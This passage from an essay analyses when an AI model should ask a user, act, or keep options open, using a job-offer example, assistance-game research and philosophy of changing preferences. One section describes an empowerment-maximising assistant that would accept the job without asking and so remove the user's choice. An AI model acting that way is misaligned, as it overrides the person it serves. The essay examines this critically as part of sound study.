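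*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation of the user's code that is sufficiently predictable according to a language model, then stops. It writes the boilerplate and leaves the design decisions to the user. With the job offer, it would fill in the user's name and address and leave the acceptance box blank. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer of them. The study is small and code is easy to change, so the results are some evidence that the method is helpful but little evidence about irreversible choices. The justification is again practical, that the assistant can be useful to most people without assuming what their goals are.

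Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, come closer to valuing options for their own sake. They begin with a moral duty to empower people, especially those with little power. But they also argue that an assistant shouldn't rely on knowing people's goals, because goals change and can't be identified from behaviour. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gave the same reason for an earlier version of the measure. Of these two arguments, only the moral duty would still apply if the assistant knew exactly what its user wanted.

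Their measure draws on Sen, who pointed out that two people with identical bicycles differ in how freely they can move around if one of them is disabled. What matters is what a person can actually do. Heitzig and Potham therefore consider every goal g that a person might have and estimate C(g), the probability that they would achieve it, with a discount for delay. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes, which empowerment ignores. Individual power is then

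I = log₂ Σ over g of C(g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1 and the suggested value is 2. A person who can be sure of achieving either of two goals has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A person with four possible goals and a half chance of achieving whichever they pursue has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Reliable options therefore count for more than a long list of doubtful ones. The work is theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham describe it as a working hypothesis that an assistant with no knowledge of people's actual goals could be both safe and useful.

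*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that, in simulated grid worlds, an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment could reduce another person's control over their surroundings. Similarly, holding the job offer for a month might keep the next candidate waiting. Heitzig and Potham's objective should in principle reduce this problem, because it combines the power of everyone affected and gives more weight to people with less power.

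Maximising options can also conflict with letting the user choose between them. Suppose living abroad would leave four careers permanently open to the user, while staying would leave two. While the offer is open, the user has six possibilities, or about 2.6 bits. They would have 2 bits after moving and only 1 after staying. If the user is equally likely to go or stay, asking them leads to an average of 1.5 bits in each later month. An assistant that maximised the monthly total of the user's bits would therefore accept the job without asking if it looked ahead more than a month or two. A user who wanted to stay at home would then have lost the choice that mattered to them, despite having more careers open. Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure is more complicated than this sum, but it also rewards steering people towards situations in which they have more power.

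## Could the user have answered if asked?

Keeping the job offer open is worth 2, before any holding cost, in both the off-switch game and Kreps's menu model. In the game, the user already knows whether moving is worth +8 or −4, while in Kreps's model they won't know until later. One way to tell these situations apart is to ask the user today and work out how much of the 2 is left after asking.

### What a question is worth

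Let θ be the value of moving to the user, and let s be what the user can report about it today, which might be a firm yes, a hesitant no or a shrug. If the assistant learns nothing, the expected value of its choice is max(E[θ], 0), which is 2. If it asks and then chooses what looks best given the answer, the expected value is E[max(E[θ | s], 0)]. If θ were known before the choice, the expected value would be E[max(θ, 0)], which is 4.

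The total quasi-option value is the gap between the 2 and the 4, and the payoff from asking divides that gap into two parts:

Total = E[max(θ, 0)] − max(E[θ], 0)

Gained by asking = E[max(E[θ | s], 0)] − max(E[θ], 0)

Gained only by later learning = E[max(θ, 0)] − E[max(E[θ | s], 0)]

The two gains always sum to the total because the payoff from asking cancels when we add them. Neither gain can be negative, because an assistant that correctly interprets an answer or later news can ignore it if it doesn't help.

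| User | Payoff from asking today and acting on the answer | Gained by asking | Gained only by later learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Has no idea | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Leans yes or no, equally often, and is right three times in four | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

In the last row, when the user leans towards yes, moving is worth ¾ × 8 − ¼ × 4 = 5 on average, so the assistant accepts. When they lean towards no, moving is worth ¼ × 8 − ¾ × 4 = −1 on average, so the assistant declines and gets 0. The average of 5 and 0 is 2.5.

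Holding the offer for a month after asking lowers the payoff by 1, so the assistant should do it only if what the user learns in that month is worth more than 1. It is worth 0 for a user who already knows what they want, so the assistant should act on their answer at once. For a user who has no idea, it is worth 2, so the assistant should hold the offer.

If the user leans one way, the assistant has more reason to hold the offer when they lean towards refusing it. After a yes, accepting now and waiting for the truth are both worth 5 (for waiting, ¾ × 8 − 1). After a no, declining is worth 0 and waiting is worth 1 (¼ × 8 − 1). Declining is also irreversible if the employer hires somebody else, and with these payoffs a mistaken refusal forgoes 8, while a mistaken move loses only 4. If the user's leanings were right more than three times in four, the assistant should accept immediately after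 a yes. After a no, it should hold unless they were right more than seven times in eight.

### Whether the question can come first

An assistant can usually ask its user a question before doing anything final. The assistant's uncertainty about the user is then a reason to ask, but it is no reason to keep options open once the user has answered fully.

Sometimes the assistant has to act before it can ask. Suppose the employer wants a reply tonight, and the user, who knows exactly what they want, is on a two-day hike without a phone signal. If the monthly cost of 1 builds up evenly, two days cost about 0.07. Holding the offer until the user is back is then worth about 3.93, compared with 2 for accepting without knowing what the user wants. This is real quasi-option value, and it comes entirely from the assistant's ignorance. Turner and colleagues' model, in which the user's answer arrives at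 a random moment, fits this case well. But the value disappears once the user has answered.

A user can't tell the assistant what they don't know, and asking them can even do harm. If the user feels obliged to answer and says yes or no at random, an assistant that trusts the answer gets 1 on average, half what it would have got without asking. The assistant should at least let the user say "I don't know".

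### Wrong answers and uncertain answers

A user whose answers are right three times in four may be unsure what they want, or may know and sometimes misreport it. The assistant often can't tell which from a single answer. The answer is equally useful in either case, but what the assistant should do next depends on which is true.

If the user knows the answer but gets it wrong because they misread the message or were in a bad mood, the assistant can ask again. If it asks on three separate days and the errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 84% of the time, and following it raises the gain from asking from 0.5 to about 1.06. An unsure user who has learned nothing in between will give the same hesitant answer three times, so the gain stays at 0.5. That user needs new evidence, which may take the month to get.

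*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) considers people, such as architects, who know what they are aiming for but can't describe it accurately. These people also have biases they are unaware of, so some of their errors don't average out. The assistant makes suggestions, which the person can reject. It infers both the goal and the biases from the person's reactions, since a refusal might reflect either. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, an assistant that allowed for biases did better than one that didn't.

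Someone who can't explain what they want from a job, but reliably recognises it in a concrete offer, counts as a user who knows what they want. The assistant has to find a question they can answer. Asking whether they would take a particular offer may work when asking what matters to them doesn't.

A user can also change their answer without having made a mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between options they can't compare will look like someone who makes errors. Given the same pair twice, they may pick at random and contradict themselves. If an assistant asked such a user about the job three times, one answer would always get a majority, and the assistant might wrongly take it for the user's true preference. The paper points out that companies usually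 collect the preference data used to train language models by making people name a winner, and it concludes that a model of the user has to allow for incomplete preferences.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, a rational user knows everything relevant, so deferring to them is never worse than acting alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* removes that guarantee by giving the user and the assistant different partial views of the situation.

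Its main example is about deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has written code that suits only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. These are the payoffs from running the code, and not running it is worth 0:

| Computer | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
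|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So the best plan sometimes has the assistant act without asking, even though both players are rational and want the same thing. Under this plan, a user who is asked can also infer that the code is the newer kind, which would crash an older machine.

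More generally, if the user's observations contain all the useful information in the assistant's, some optimal plan has the assistant always defer, and in the reverse case some optimal plan has it never defer. In the job offer example, the first case applies when the user knows their own preferences. When neither side knows anything, both cases apply, and asking and accepting are each worth 2.

An assistant should sometimes defer less when its user knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should ask every time if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the full number, the best plan has the assistant run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. How often a good assistant asks is therefore a poor measure of how much its user knows.

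The game has only one round and no penalty for asking, so it leaves out anything the user might learn later. It shows whose present knowledge should settle the choice, but the gain from later learning has to be added separately.

### An assistant that predicts better than the user

The distinction between asking the user and waiting for them to learn more assumed that the assistant had no information of its own about them. The case is harder when the user is unsure but the assistant can forecast how they will feel, perhaps from years of messages and the experience of thousands of people who moved.

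If the forecast is right nine times in ten, acting on it today is worth ½ × (0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 4) = 3.4, while waiting a month for certainty is worth 3. As with the user's own leaning, waiting can still be worthwhile after an unfavourable forecast unless the forecast is right more than seven times in eight. Above that accuracy, waiting isn't worthwhile whichever way the forecast goes, even if the user is completely undecided, because enough of the information already exists, as it does with the DNA test that Russell imagines.

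A good deal of older research suggests that an assistant may predict a user's reactions better than the user can. Yeomans and colleagues found in 2019 that recommender systems predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than the person's friends and family did. In a 2009 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people forecast their own reaction to something more accurately after hearing how a stranger had reacted to it than after getting a description of it.

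*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested people's forecasts of their own taste against a recommender, which the joke study didn't do. It used data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that had asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Of 26,020 such guesses, 551 were followed by a real rating at least a day later. These guesses correlated with the later ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding the member's guess to all the information available to the recommenders reduced the squared prediction error by 26%.

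The machines did better relative to the members on other measures. In predicting which of two films a member would prefer, the members were right 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On old films with many ratings, the machines matched or beat the members. The sample is also selective, since people mostly rate films they chose to watch.

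A film fan has seen hundreds of films, whereas someone considering emigrating who has never lived abroad has hardly any experience to draw on, which favours the assistant. But the assistant has far less data on how people felt after moving than MovieLens has on films, and the user may know something about their relationship with their mother that no record contains. Chen and colleagues' result on combining the two sources is probably the most useful one here.

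Suppose the user's leaning and the assistant's forecast are each right three times in four, and their errors are independent. They agree in five cases out of eight, and when they do, they are right 90% of the time, so the assistant should act at once. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, and holding the offer is worth 3. Holding only after a disagreement is worth 3.25 overall, compared with 3 for always waiting and about 2.9 for always acting today.

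A good forecast removes the need to delay for lack of information, but that doesn't mean the assistant should decide alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers to the user. An assistant that expects the user to love living abroad can say so, explain why, and let them choose. If the user gives the forecast the weight it deserves, this loses nothing, and it preserves whatever value there is in making the choice oneself.

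Giving the user the full month needs a different justification. One is that the assistant's forecast may be less accurate than it believes. If it expects to be right 90% of the time but is right only 70% of the time, acting today is worth only 2.2 and waiting would have been better. Another reason, which may be a good one but isn't quasi-option value, is that the user should form the view themselves before anybody acts on it, even if the assistant could have predicted it.

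### Experiments on when to ask

Several recent systems calculate the gain from asking with a method similar to the formula. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists what the user might want and assigns a probability to each possibility. It then simulates possible answers to each candidate question and estimates how much they would improve its final action. It asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds a fixed penalty per question, and otherwise acts.

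The tests covered guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, recommending flights, and shopping with details removed from the request. The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, which a designer has to tune for each task. The new method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did poorly when each question carried a large penalty. In one set of tests at the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that asked nothing would have scored 0.

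*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends an assistance game so that the user can correct the assistant after it acts. In a simulated kitchen, the user has hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk or for having drinks served first. When given examples of other users, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%.

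They also tested assistants on ambiguous factual questions. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, the new assistant asked fewer questions beforehand, because answering first and letting the user object was often just as good. The theory of quasi-option value would predict this, since an action that someone can easily correct is hardly irreversible. Accepting a job abroad is much harder to reverse. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and generally asked *fewer* clarifying questions when they had more time to think.

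People seem to face a similar calculation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) analyses human clarification questions in terms of expected regret, which is how much worse one expects to do by acting now than with full information. For the job offer, the expected regret of accepting today is 2, the same as the total quasi-option value. But asking is worth less than that whenever the other person doesn't fully know the answer.

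In the experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the right answer is fixed before the conversation starts, and the simulated user replies based on it. The user may be inattentive or express the answer badly, but always has one to give. These tests therefore measure the gain from asking, but provide almost no evidence about users who would need the month before they could answer.

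### Users who can't answer yet

In *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel assistants, simulated users can't state some of their preferences until the assistant mentions a relevant feature. A runner who doesn't know that shoes with carbon-fibre plates exist might want them after hearing about them, but wouldn't mention them if asked "Is there anything else you'd like?" The five models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on shopping preferences that a direct question would reveal, but only 0.09 to 0.30 on these "triggered" ones. Prompting the models to think about their uncertainty made no consistent difference.

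In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) began by asking 25 participants about ten features of a sweater they were to imagine buying, such as its price, neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. None of them answered every question unaided. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. The study shows that people often can't answer a question as first asked but can after seeing examples or getting an explanation, though a stated preference about an imaginary sweater is weak evidence of what somebody would be happy wearing.

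This matters for the job offer because s can change. Suppose the user spends an evening on a candid account of an ordinary week in the new city, and goes from having no idea to a leaning that is right three times in four. The gain available today rises from 0 to 0.5, and the gain that depends on learning more later falls from 2 to 1.5. An assistant should try this before concluding that only time will help.

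The assistants that Saracay and colleagues tested were bad at helping users who couldn't yet state all their preferences. In their simulated shop, GPT-5.2 led the user to the right item 57% of the time when the user could answer any question, and 28% of the time when the user needed an example or an explanation before they could state some preferences. None of the five models explained technical features without being asked. Even in this study, each simulated user has a fixed target, copied from something a real customer bought or rated highly.

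The largest of these studies with real, undecided users is *DiscoverLLM*, in which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to offer contrasting drafts when a user's wishes were vague and to refine a single draft once they became clearer. Then 75 people each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with this model or one of two others. Of those using the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with instructions to help users discover what they wanted. If the three groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. The participants' comments are more informative. Some said that the instructed model's options had given them ideas of their own, and some felt that the trained model had anticipated what they were thinking.

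Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their training method models discovery, in which the assistant can only bring out wishes the user is already disposed to have. They checked the 75 conversations for people who reversed a preference they had expressed, and found 4. But these were writing tasks that took about 15 minutes and could be revised at any point, so people may well reverse themselves more often during a month of thinking about emigrating.

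## Do later preferences count as information?

Someone who spends a month thinking about emigrating may well change their mind. The new view sometimes corrects the old one and sometimes only replaces it. The formula for quasi-option value doesn't distinguish these cases, because it treats whatever the user ends up preferring as the truth about θ.

Suppose the user will end the month valuing the move at either +8 or −4, with equal probability. If that later view is the right standard, the calculation is the same as in the original example. Holding the offer is worth 3 and accepting now is worth 2, so the assistant should hold.

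Now suppose the user already values the move at +8, has thought about it carefully, and is right to judge by that value. After the month, they will still hold one of the same two views, at the same odds. Accepting today is worth 8. If the assistant holds the offer, the user will go half the time, for a payoff of 7, and turn down a good move the other half, for a payoff of −1. Holding is still worth 3 on average, but that is now 5 less than accepting today.

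More generally, if the user values the move at v today, only that valuation counts, and the user's later view is equally likely to favor or oppose the move, then waiting is worth v/2 − 1. This is always less than the larger of v and 0, so the assistant should never wait. The odds of the later views are the same in both cases, so the advice depends on which view counts.

### Refining one's values

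London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected value under fairly general conditions. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare wild orange and both want it. Their interests seem to conflict completely until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Divide the orange" covered several options, and giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker suits both very well.

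In the model, an agent starts with coarse options such as "move". Thinking splits an option A into two finer versions that the agent had not previously told apart. The agent doesn't know in advance what these versions will turn out to be worth, but has a probability distribution over their values, u₁ and u₂, and over q, the probability that taking A would have meant taking the version worth u₁. London and Mohseni then require that

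U₀(A) = E[ q u₁ + (1 − q) u₂ ]

The reflection condition requires the agent's present valuation of A to equal the valuation they expect to have after thinking more. Someone who expects to value an option more after further thought should already value it more now. Philosophers have long discussed a similar principle for beliefs, under which your confidence in something today should equal the confidence you expect to have later.

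London and Mohseni also assume that the agent sees some chance that the two versions differ in value. They prove that the agent's best option after refining is then worth strictly more, on average, than the best option now. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and is above it when the numbers differ.

In the job offer example, suppose the user could move alone or with a friend who is also looking for work there. The user expects one of these to be worth 5 and the other −1, but hasn't yet worked out which. If they committed to moving today, they would be equally likely to end up with either, so the move is worth 2 on average. After thinking it through, they can pick the one worth 5. Even if that takes the whole month, they end up with 4 instead of 2.

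Refinement can also help someone who is torn between two values and has no idea how to weigh them. A user who cares about both a career and an ageing parent might find a version of the move, perhaps with one week a month at home, that is better for both than anything they had considered. London and Mohseni prove that this has a positive probability if the user's beliefs allow for it, but that probability may be small.

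Their main theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by thinking. They also show that if each round of thinking brings a fixed loss and the gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least as large as that loss.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the original job offer. London and Mohseni's agent gains by choosing the better version of an option, but nobody can choose "move and love it" over "move and miss home". London and Mohseni also set aside the transformative changes that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit discuss. The agents in the theorem work out more precisely what they are already committed to, and don't acquire new commitments. But the reflection condition is still useful for the job offer, because it compares what the user thinks now with what they expect to think later.

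### What the condition can rule out

| Situation | Present valuation of moving | Expected later valuation | Accept now | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The later view is the right standard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The present view is the right standard, and the later view is random | 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| The present view is the right standard, and the later view is random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The reflection condition fails when the user values the move at 8 now but expects to value it at 2 on average later. The 8 may be careless. If the user thinks a month of reflection would make them better informed, they should lower their valuation today. But if they have considered this and still value the move at 8, they can't regard the expected change as learning. It is preference drift, a change in what someone prefers that doesn't consist in discovering something already true of them.

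*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives an example of a future belief that nobody should adopt in advance. Someone has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows from experience that in ten minutes they will be very confident that they are floating in outer space. Knowing this gives them no reason to believe it now.

The reflection condition can rule out learning but can't establish it. Suppose the user values the move at 2, stands by that figure, and knows that their mood on the last day of the month will push it to +8 or −4 with equal chance. The average is still 2, so the condition holds. But by the user's own standard, the move is worth 2 whatever their mood. If they wait, they will make the move only half the time and lose 1 for the month, for an expected total of 0. This is no objection to London and Mohseni, because they don't offer the condition as a test of whether a change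 is learning.

Unlike a mood swing, a change of values can be perfectly rational, and still not be a discovery. Pettigrew describes Franklin, who would rather give to health charities than to educational ones but expects to reverse that order by retirement, as many of his relatives have done. Franklin thinks both rankings are reasonable and that he will move from one to the other reasonably. Pettigrew thinks Franklin has no obligation to adopt the later ranking now.

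It would be easier to call such changes learning if values were estimates of something. Pettigrew considers the view that there is a single correct scale of value and that people's own values are their best guesses about it. Effie is 20 and wondering whether to join the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1 on the correct scale, and a civilian's life is worth 5, so she is indifferent. At 30 she will be 90% sure one way or the other, and will value soldiering at either 8.2 or 1.8. These average 5, so the reflection condition holds. If she could postpone the decision until then without loss, she would be equally likely to choose soldiering at 8.2 or civilian life at 5. That averages 6.6, and the gain of 1.6 is ordinary quasi-option value.

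Pettigrew rejects the view because it requires too many facts about value. Most people accept that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. It is much harder to believe there are facts about exactly how much better or worse it is to study particle physics than to play in a band, or to live abroad than to stay near one's parents.

### Changes that alter no choice

Even if the later view has complete authority, it may give no reason to wait. In *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) asked how quickly society should use up a resource such as oil when future people may value it more or less than people do now. In their model, a planner has a fixed stock, and whatever people consume cannot be replaced. At some unknown date, the value of consuming the resource is multiplied by 1 + α with probability q, or by 1 − β with probability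 1 − q.

If the multiplier averages 1, the best plan is the same as if tastes were certain never to change, even though the decision is irreversible and the future is uncertain. Suppose people will come to value oil either 50% more or 50% less, with equal probability. Learning which won't change any later choice, because multiplying every later year's value by the same number doesn't change the best way to divide the remaining oil among those years. There is also no reason to save more oil beforehand, since the oil left over is worth the same on average as it would have been without the change. The planner should conserve more only if the multiplier is expected to be above 1.

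The same would be true of the job offer if, over the month, everything in the user's life came to matter either 50% more or 50% less to them. A move worth 2 now would then be worth either 3 or 1, so they would go either way.

The result changes when people also value what remains of the stock, as they do with a forest. In this version, the value of the standing forest rises or falls at the unknown date, while the value of using it up stays the same. The news now changes how the two values compare, so it can change what people do next. They can cut down more of the forest if it comes to matter less, but if it comes to matter more, they can stop cutting but can't restore what they have already cut down.

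Even then, uncertainty doesn't always favour conservation. Beltratti and colleagues show that the possibility that tastes will change can increase, reduce or leave unchanged the amount worth preserving before the news arrives. If the forest is unlikely to become more valuable, the planner should preserve less.

The original job offer resembles the forest more than the oil, because the user's later view could reverse the ranking of moving and staying. But Beltratti and colleagues assume that later preferences count. Their planner acts for future generations, and it seems natural that the preferences of the people who will live with the forest should help determine its value. With the job offer, the earlier and later views belong to the same person, and it is less obvious that the later one should prevail.

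### Dividing authority among past, present and future selves

Pettigrew uses emigration as an example of this problem. Should someone decide by their current values, or by the ones they would have after moving? His proposal is a compromise. He treats a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves, and gives each self a weight. The value of taking action a in a possible state of the world s is

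U(a, s) = Σ αᵢ Uᵢ(a, s)

where Uᵢ is how self i values the result and the weights αᵢ sum to 1. The person then averages U over the possible states, using their current beliefs about how likely each one is.

Pettigrew averages the values of the different selves but not their beliefs, and he explains why by comparing the selves to a group. If you make a decision for a group whose members share the same values, you can listen to everyone's opinions about the facts and then rely on your own updated beliefs. Nobody can complain of unfairness, because everyone was trying to get at the same truth. But if the members have different values and you rely on your own, they can complain even if you first listened carefully to what they wanted, because you gave their values no weight. On this account, a forecast of the user's later preferences is information about what a future self will want, but it doesn't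 settle how much that should matter.

For the job offer, let w be the weight of the later self and 1 − w the weight of the present self, who values moving at 8. Suppose the later view doesn't depend on what the user does today, and that the later self will act on it if the offer is still open. If the later self also values moving at 8, the weights make no difference. If the later self values it at −4, moving today is worth 8(1 − w) − 4w, or 8 − 12w. Accepting today is therefore worth 8 − 6w on average, while holding is worth 3. The assistant should hold only if the later self has more than five sixths of the weight.

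If the present self values moving at 2 instead, accepting is worth 2 and holding is worth 3w, so the threshold for w falls to two thirds. A later view therefore needs most, but not all, of the authority to generate quasi-option value.

Pettigrew finds very few rational constraints on the weights. His main suggestion is that people might give more weight to selves who share more of their memories, beliefs and values. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a young Russian socialist arranges to give away the estates he will one day inherit. The young man fears he will become more conservative, so he makes his wife promise not to let him cancel the arrangement. Years later he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man can't release her from a promise she made to someone with such different ideals.

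By this reasoning, a later self who is miserable abroad should get less weight, because their view of the move is so far from the present self's. That makes five sixths hard to reach. But emigration can last for decades, and the user may have many later selves who agree with one another. Pettigrew makes a similar point about careers, which people usually choose when most of their selves are in the future.

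Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory offers little practical guidance because so much depends on weights it leaves open. In one example, Fernando can commit now to giving 10% of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's considerations favour his present self, so he should commit to the donation. Burri then reverses the example with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows that she will later prefer to give to charity. By the same considerations, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable to give more weight to the morally better values, and points out that Pettigrew's theory allows this too.

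Burri is right that the theory can't settle what Fernanda should do. It is more useful for identifying the source of a disagreement. Two people who agree on every number in the job offer can still disagree about whether to hold it, because one would give the later self half the weight and the other would give it nearly all.

Pettigrew shows why it isn't enough to ask which choice someone will be glad to have made. Suppose you are choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one, and have no preference today. Whichever you read, you will become absorbed in it and be glad you chose it. But the bleak one will leave you miserable, so the cheerful one is the better choice. Similarly, a user might be glad they had moved if they moved, and glad they had stayed if they stayed, so an assistant that checked only for later approval could justify either. Pettigrew has also discussed the worry that people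 may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

### When a later wish has no authority

Some later wishes deserve no weight, even by the standards of the person who has them. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who wants a vegetarian lunch but knows that by midday they will crave a hamburger. Unlike Kreps's decision-maker, this person may prefer a shorter menu. The value of a menu A is

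V(A) = max over x in A of [ u(x) + t(x) ] − max over y in A of t(y)

Here u(x) is how good option x is by the person's own standard when nothing else is available to tempt them, and t(x) is how tempting it is. The person picks the option with the highest u(x) + t(x). If that isn't the most tempting option on the menu, resisting the most tempting one makes them worse off by the difference in t(x).

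Suppose the user values moving at 8 and staying at 0, but knows that staying will become tempting as the deadline approaches, with a temptation value of 3, compared with 0 for moving. If the assistant accepts the offer today, the user gets 8. If both options stay open, the user still moves, but resisting the temptation reduces the total to 5. If the temptation value were 10, the user would give in and stay, and the open offer would be worth 0, the same as having no offer. These totals don't include the month's holding cost of 1.

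Gul and Pesendorfer add to Dekel and colleagues' model an explanation of how an option can do harm even when the person never takes it. They also insist that the person's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime. In the approach Robert Strotz introduced in 1955, the morning self and the lunchtime self want different things, so taking the hamburger off the menu helps one and harms the other. Gul and Pesendorfer use only one standard, u, and the person is simply better off without the hamburger.

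Gul and Pesendorfer assume that combining two menus never produces one that is better than the better of the two or worse than the worse. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini replied that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer also mention that temptations might accumulate. For example, a user could easily resist one friend's plea to stay, but not a month of farewell dinners.

In practice, it is hard to tell temptation from a real change of view. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who values facing death without religion. On his deathbed, Bill is terrified and wants to call a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values are the same as ever and that fear is interfering with his ability to act on them. Brenda, also an atheist, is overwhelmed by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican and finds God. She is fatally injured on the way home and asks for a priest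 too. Pettigrew thinks she really has changed, and that it is at least permissible for her to call one.

The two make the same request but came to it differently. An assistant would have the same problem if a user who had been keen to move said in the fourth week that they wanted to stay. They might have discovered how much their family means to them, or they might just be frightened. How their preference changed is better evidence than how strongly they feel on the last day, though Bill's case shows how debatable even that evidence can be. Brandt, whose view Pettigrew criticises, also thought Bill shouldn't call the priest, but for a different reason.

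### Authority for a view that doesn't exist yet

The 22-year-old with unsettled values has no considered valuation of 8 to weigh against the later view. Their present valuation of 2 is the average of the views they might form, so the reflection condition holds automatically. It would hold even if a bad week at work determined which view they formed, so it is no evidence that the later view counts as information.

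The later view also doesn't gain authority just because it has no rival. Holding the offer is worth 3 only if the view the user reaches during the month makes it right to call the move good or bad for them, and isn't merely the view they happen to have at the deadline. The payoffs and probabilities don't establish this. Callard's account offers some support for it, since she thinks the later self sets the standard that the earlier self is trying to meet. But she is describing someone who works towards a value, so her account gives much more support to a view that grows out of that work than to one that appears by chance.

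A user who has no opinion about moving may still be able to say which changes of mind they would trust. They might want the assistant to act on a view formed through language lessons and long conversations with people who live there, but not on one formed after an argument with their boss. The assistant can ask about this now. The user's answer may be wrong, because someone who only dimly understands a value may be a poor judge of what would help them understand it better. But if the user can't think of any change during the month that they would want to count, the assistant has no quasi-option value to weigh against the disadvantages of waiting.

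## Does the user learn by waiting or by trying?

A user may be willing to trust what they learn about living abroad but unable to learn it at home. In the original example, holding the offer was worth 3 because the user learned the truth during the month regardless of what anyone did. Economists call this *independent learning*. Under *dependent learning*, the user learns the truth only if someone takes a particular action. For a user who has never lived abroad, that action may be moving abroad.

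In that case, the user learns nothing from a month at home, so holding the offer is worth 1 and accepting at once is worth 2. The payoffs and odds are the same as before, and the user knows just as little about their own tastes, but the assistant no longer has a reason to wait.

### Drilling for oil and clearing a forest

Arrow and Fisher's result assumes independent learning. In 1984, J. R. Miller and F. Lad, and separately A. M. Freeman, dropped that assumption. As Attanasi and Montesano (2010) explain in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, they concluded that if a planner can learn the effects of using up a natural resource only by using some of it, the planner should develop at least a small part straight away.

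Fisher and Hanemann conceded the point in 1987, saying it hardly needed algebra, but they doubted that it applied to most of the decisions economists had in mind. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the Californian coast to learn whether there is enough oil to sell. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without clearing the forest. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, similarly distinguishes exploring a wilderness for energy from harvesting timber of known value, from which people probably learn little about what the wilderness is worth. Graham-Tomasi later added that in many cases people learn more by conserving, which strengthens the argument for caution.

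Whether the user with the job offer learns more by waiting or by trying depends on what they are unsure about. If they don't know how they would like living abroad, they will learn by trying, like the oil company. But if they have just started seeing someone at home and don't know how serious it will become, they will learn more by staying, and moving might end the relationship before they find out. An assistant that knows only that its user is "unsure about the job" can't tell whether to ask for an extension.

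It also matters how big a step the user has to take to learn anything. Freeman assumed that even the smallest development reveals the whole truth. A planner should then develop all the land if the immediate benefits are large enough, and otherwise develop the smallest possible amount and see what happens. The chance to learn is a reason to develop a little land, but not to clear all of it. Fisher and Hanemann describe the finding that quasi-option value is positive as surprisingly robust to different assumptions about learning. Under Freeman's assumption, though, that value comes from the small trial rather than from leaving the land alone.

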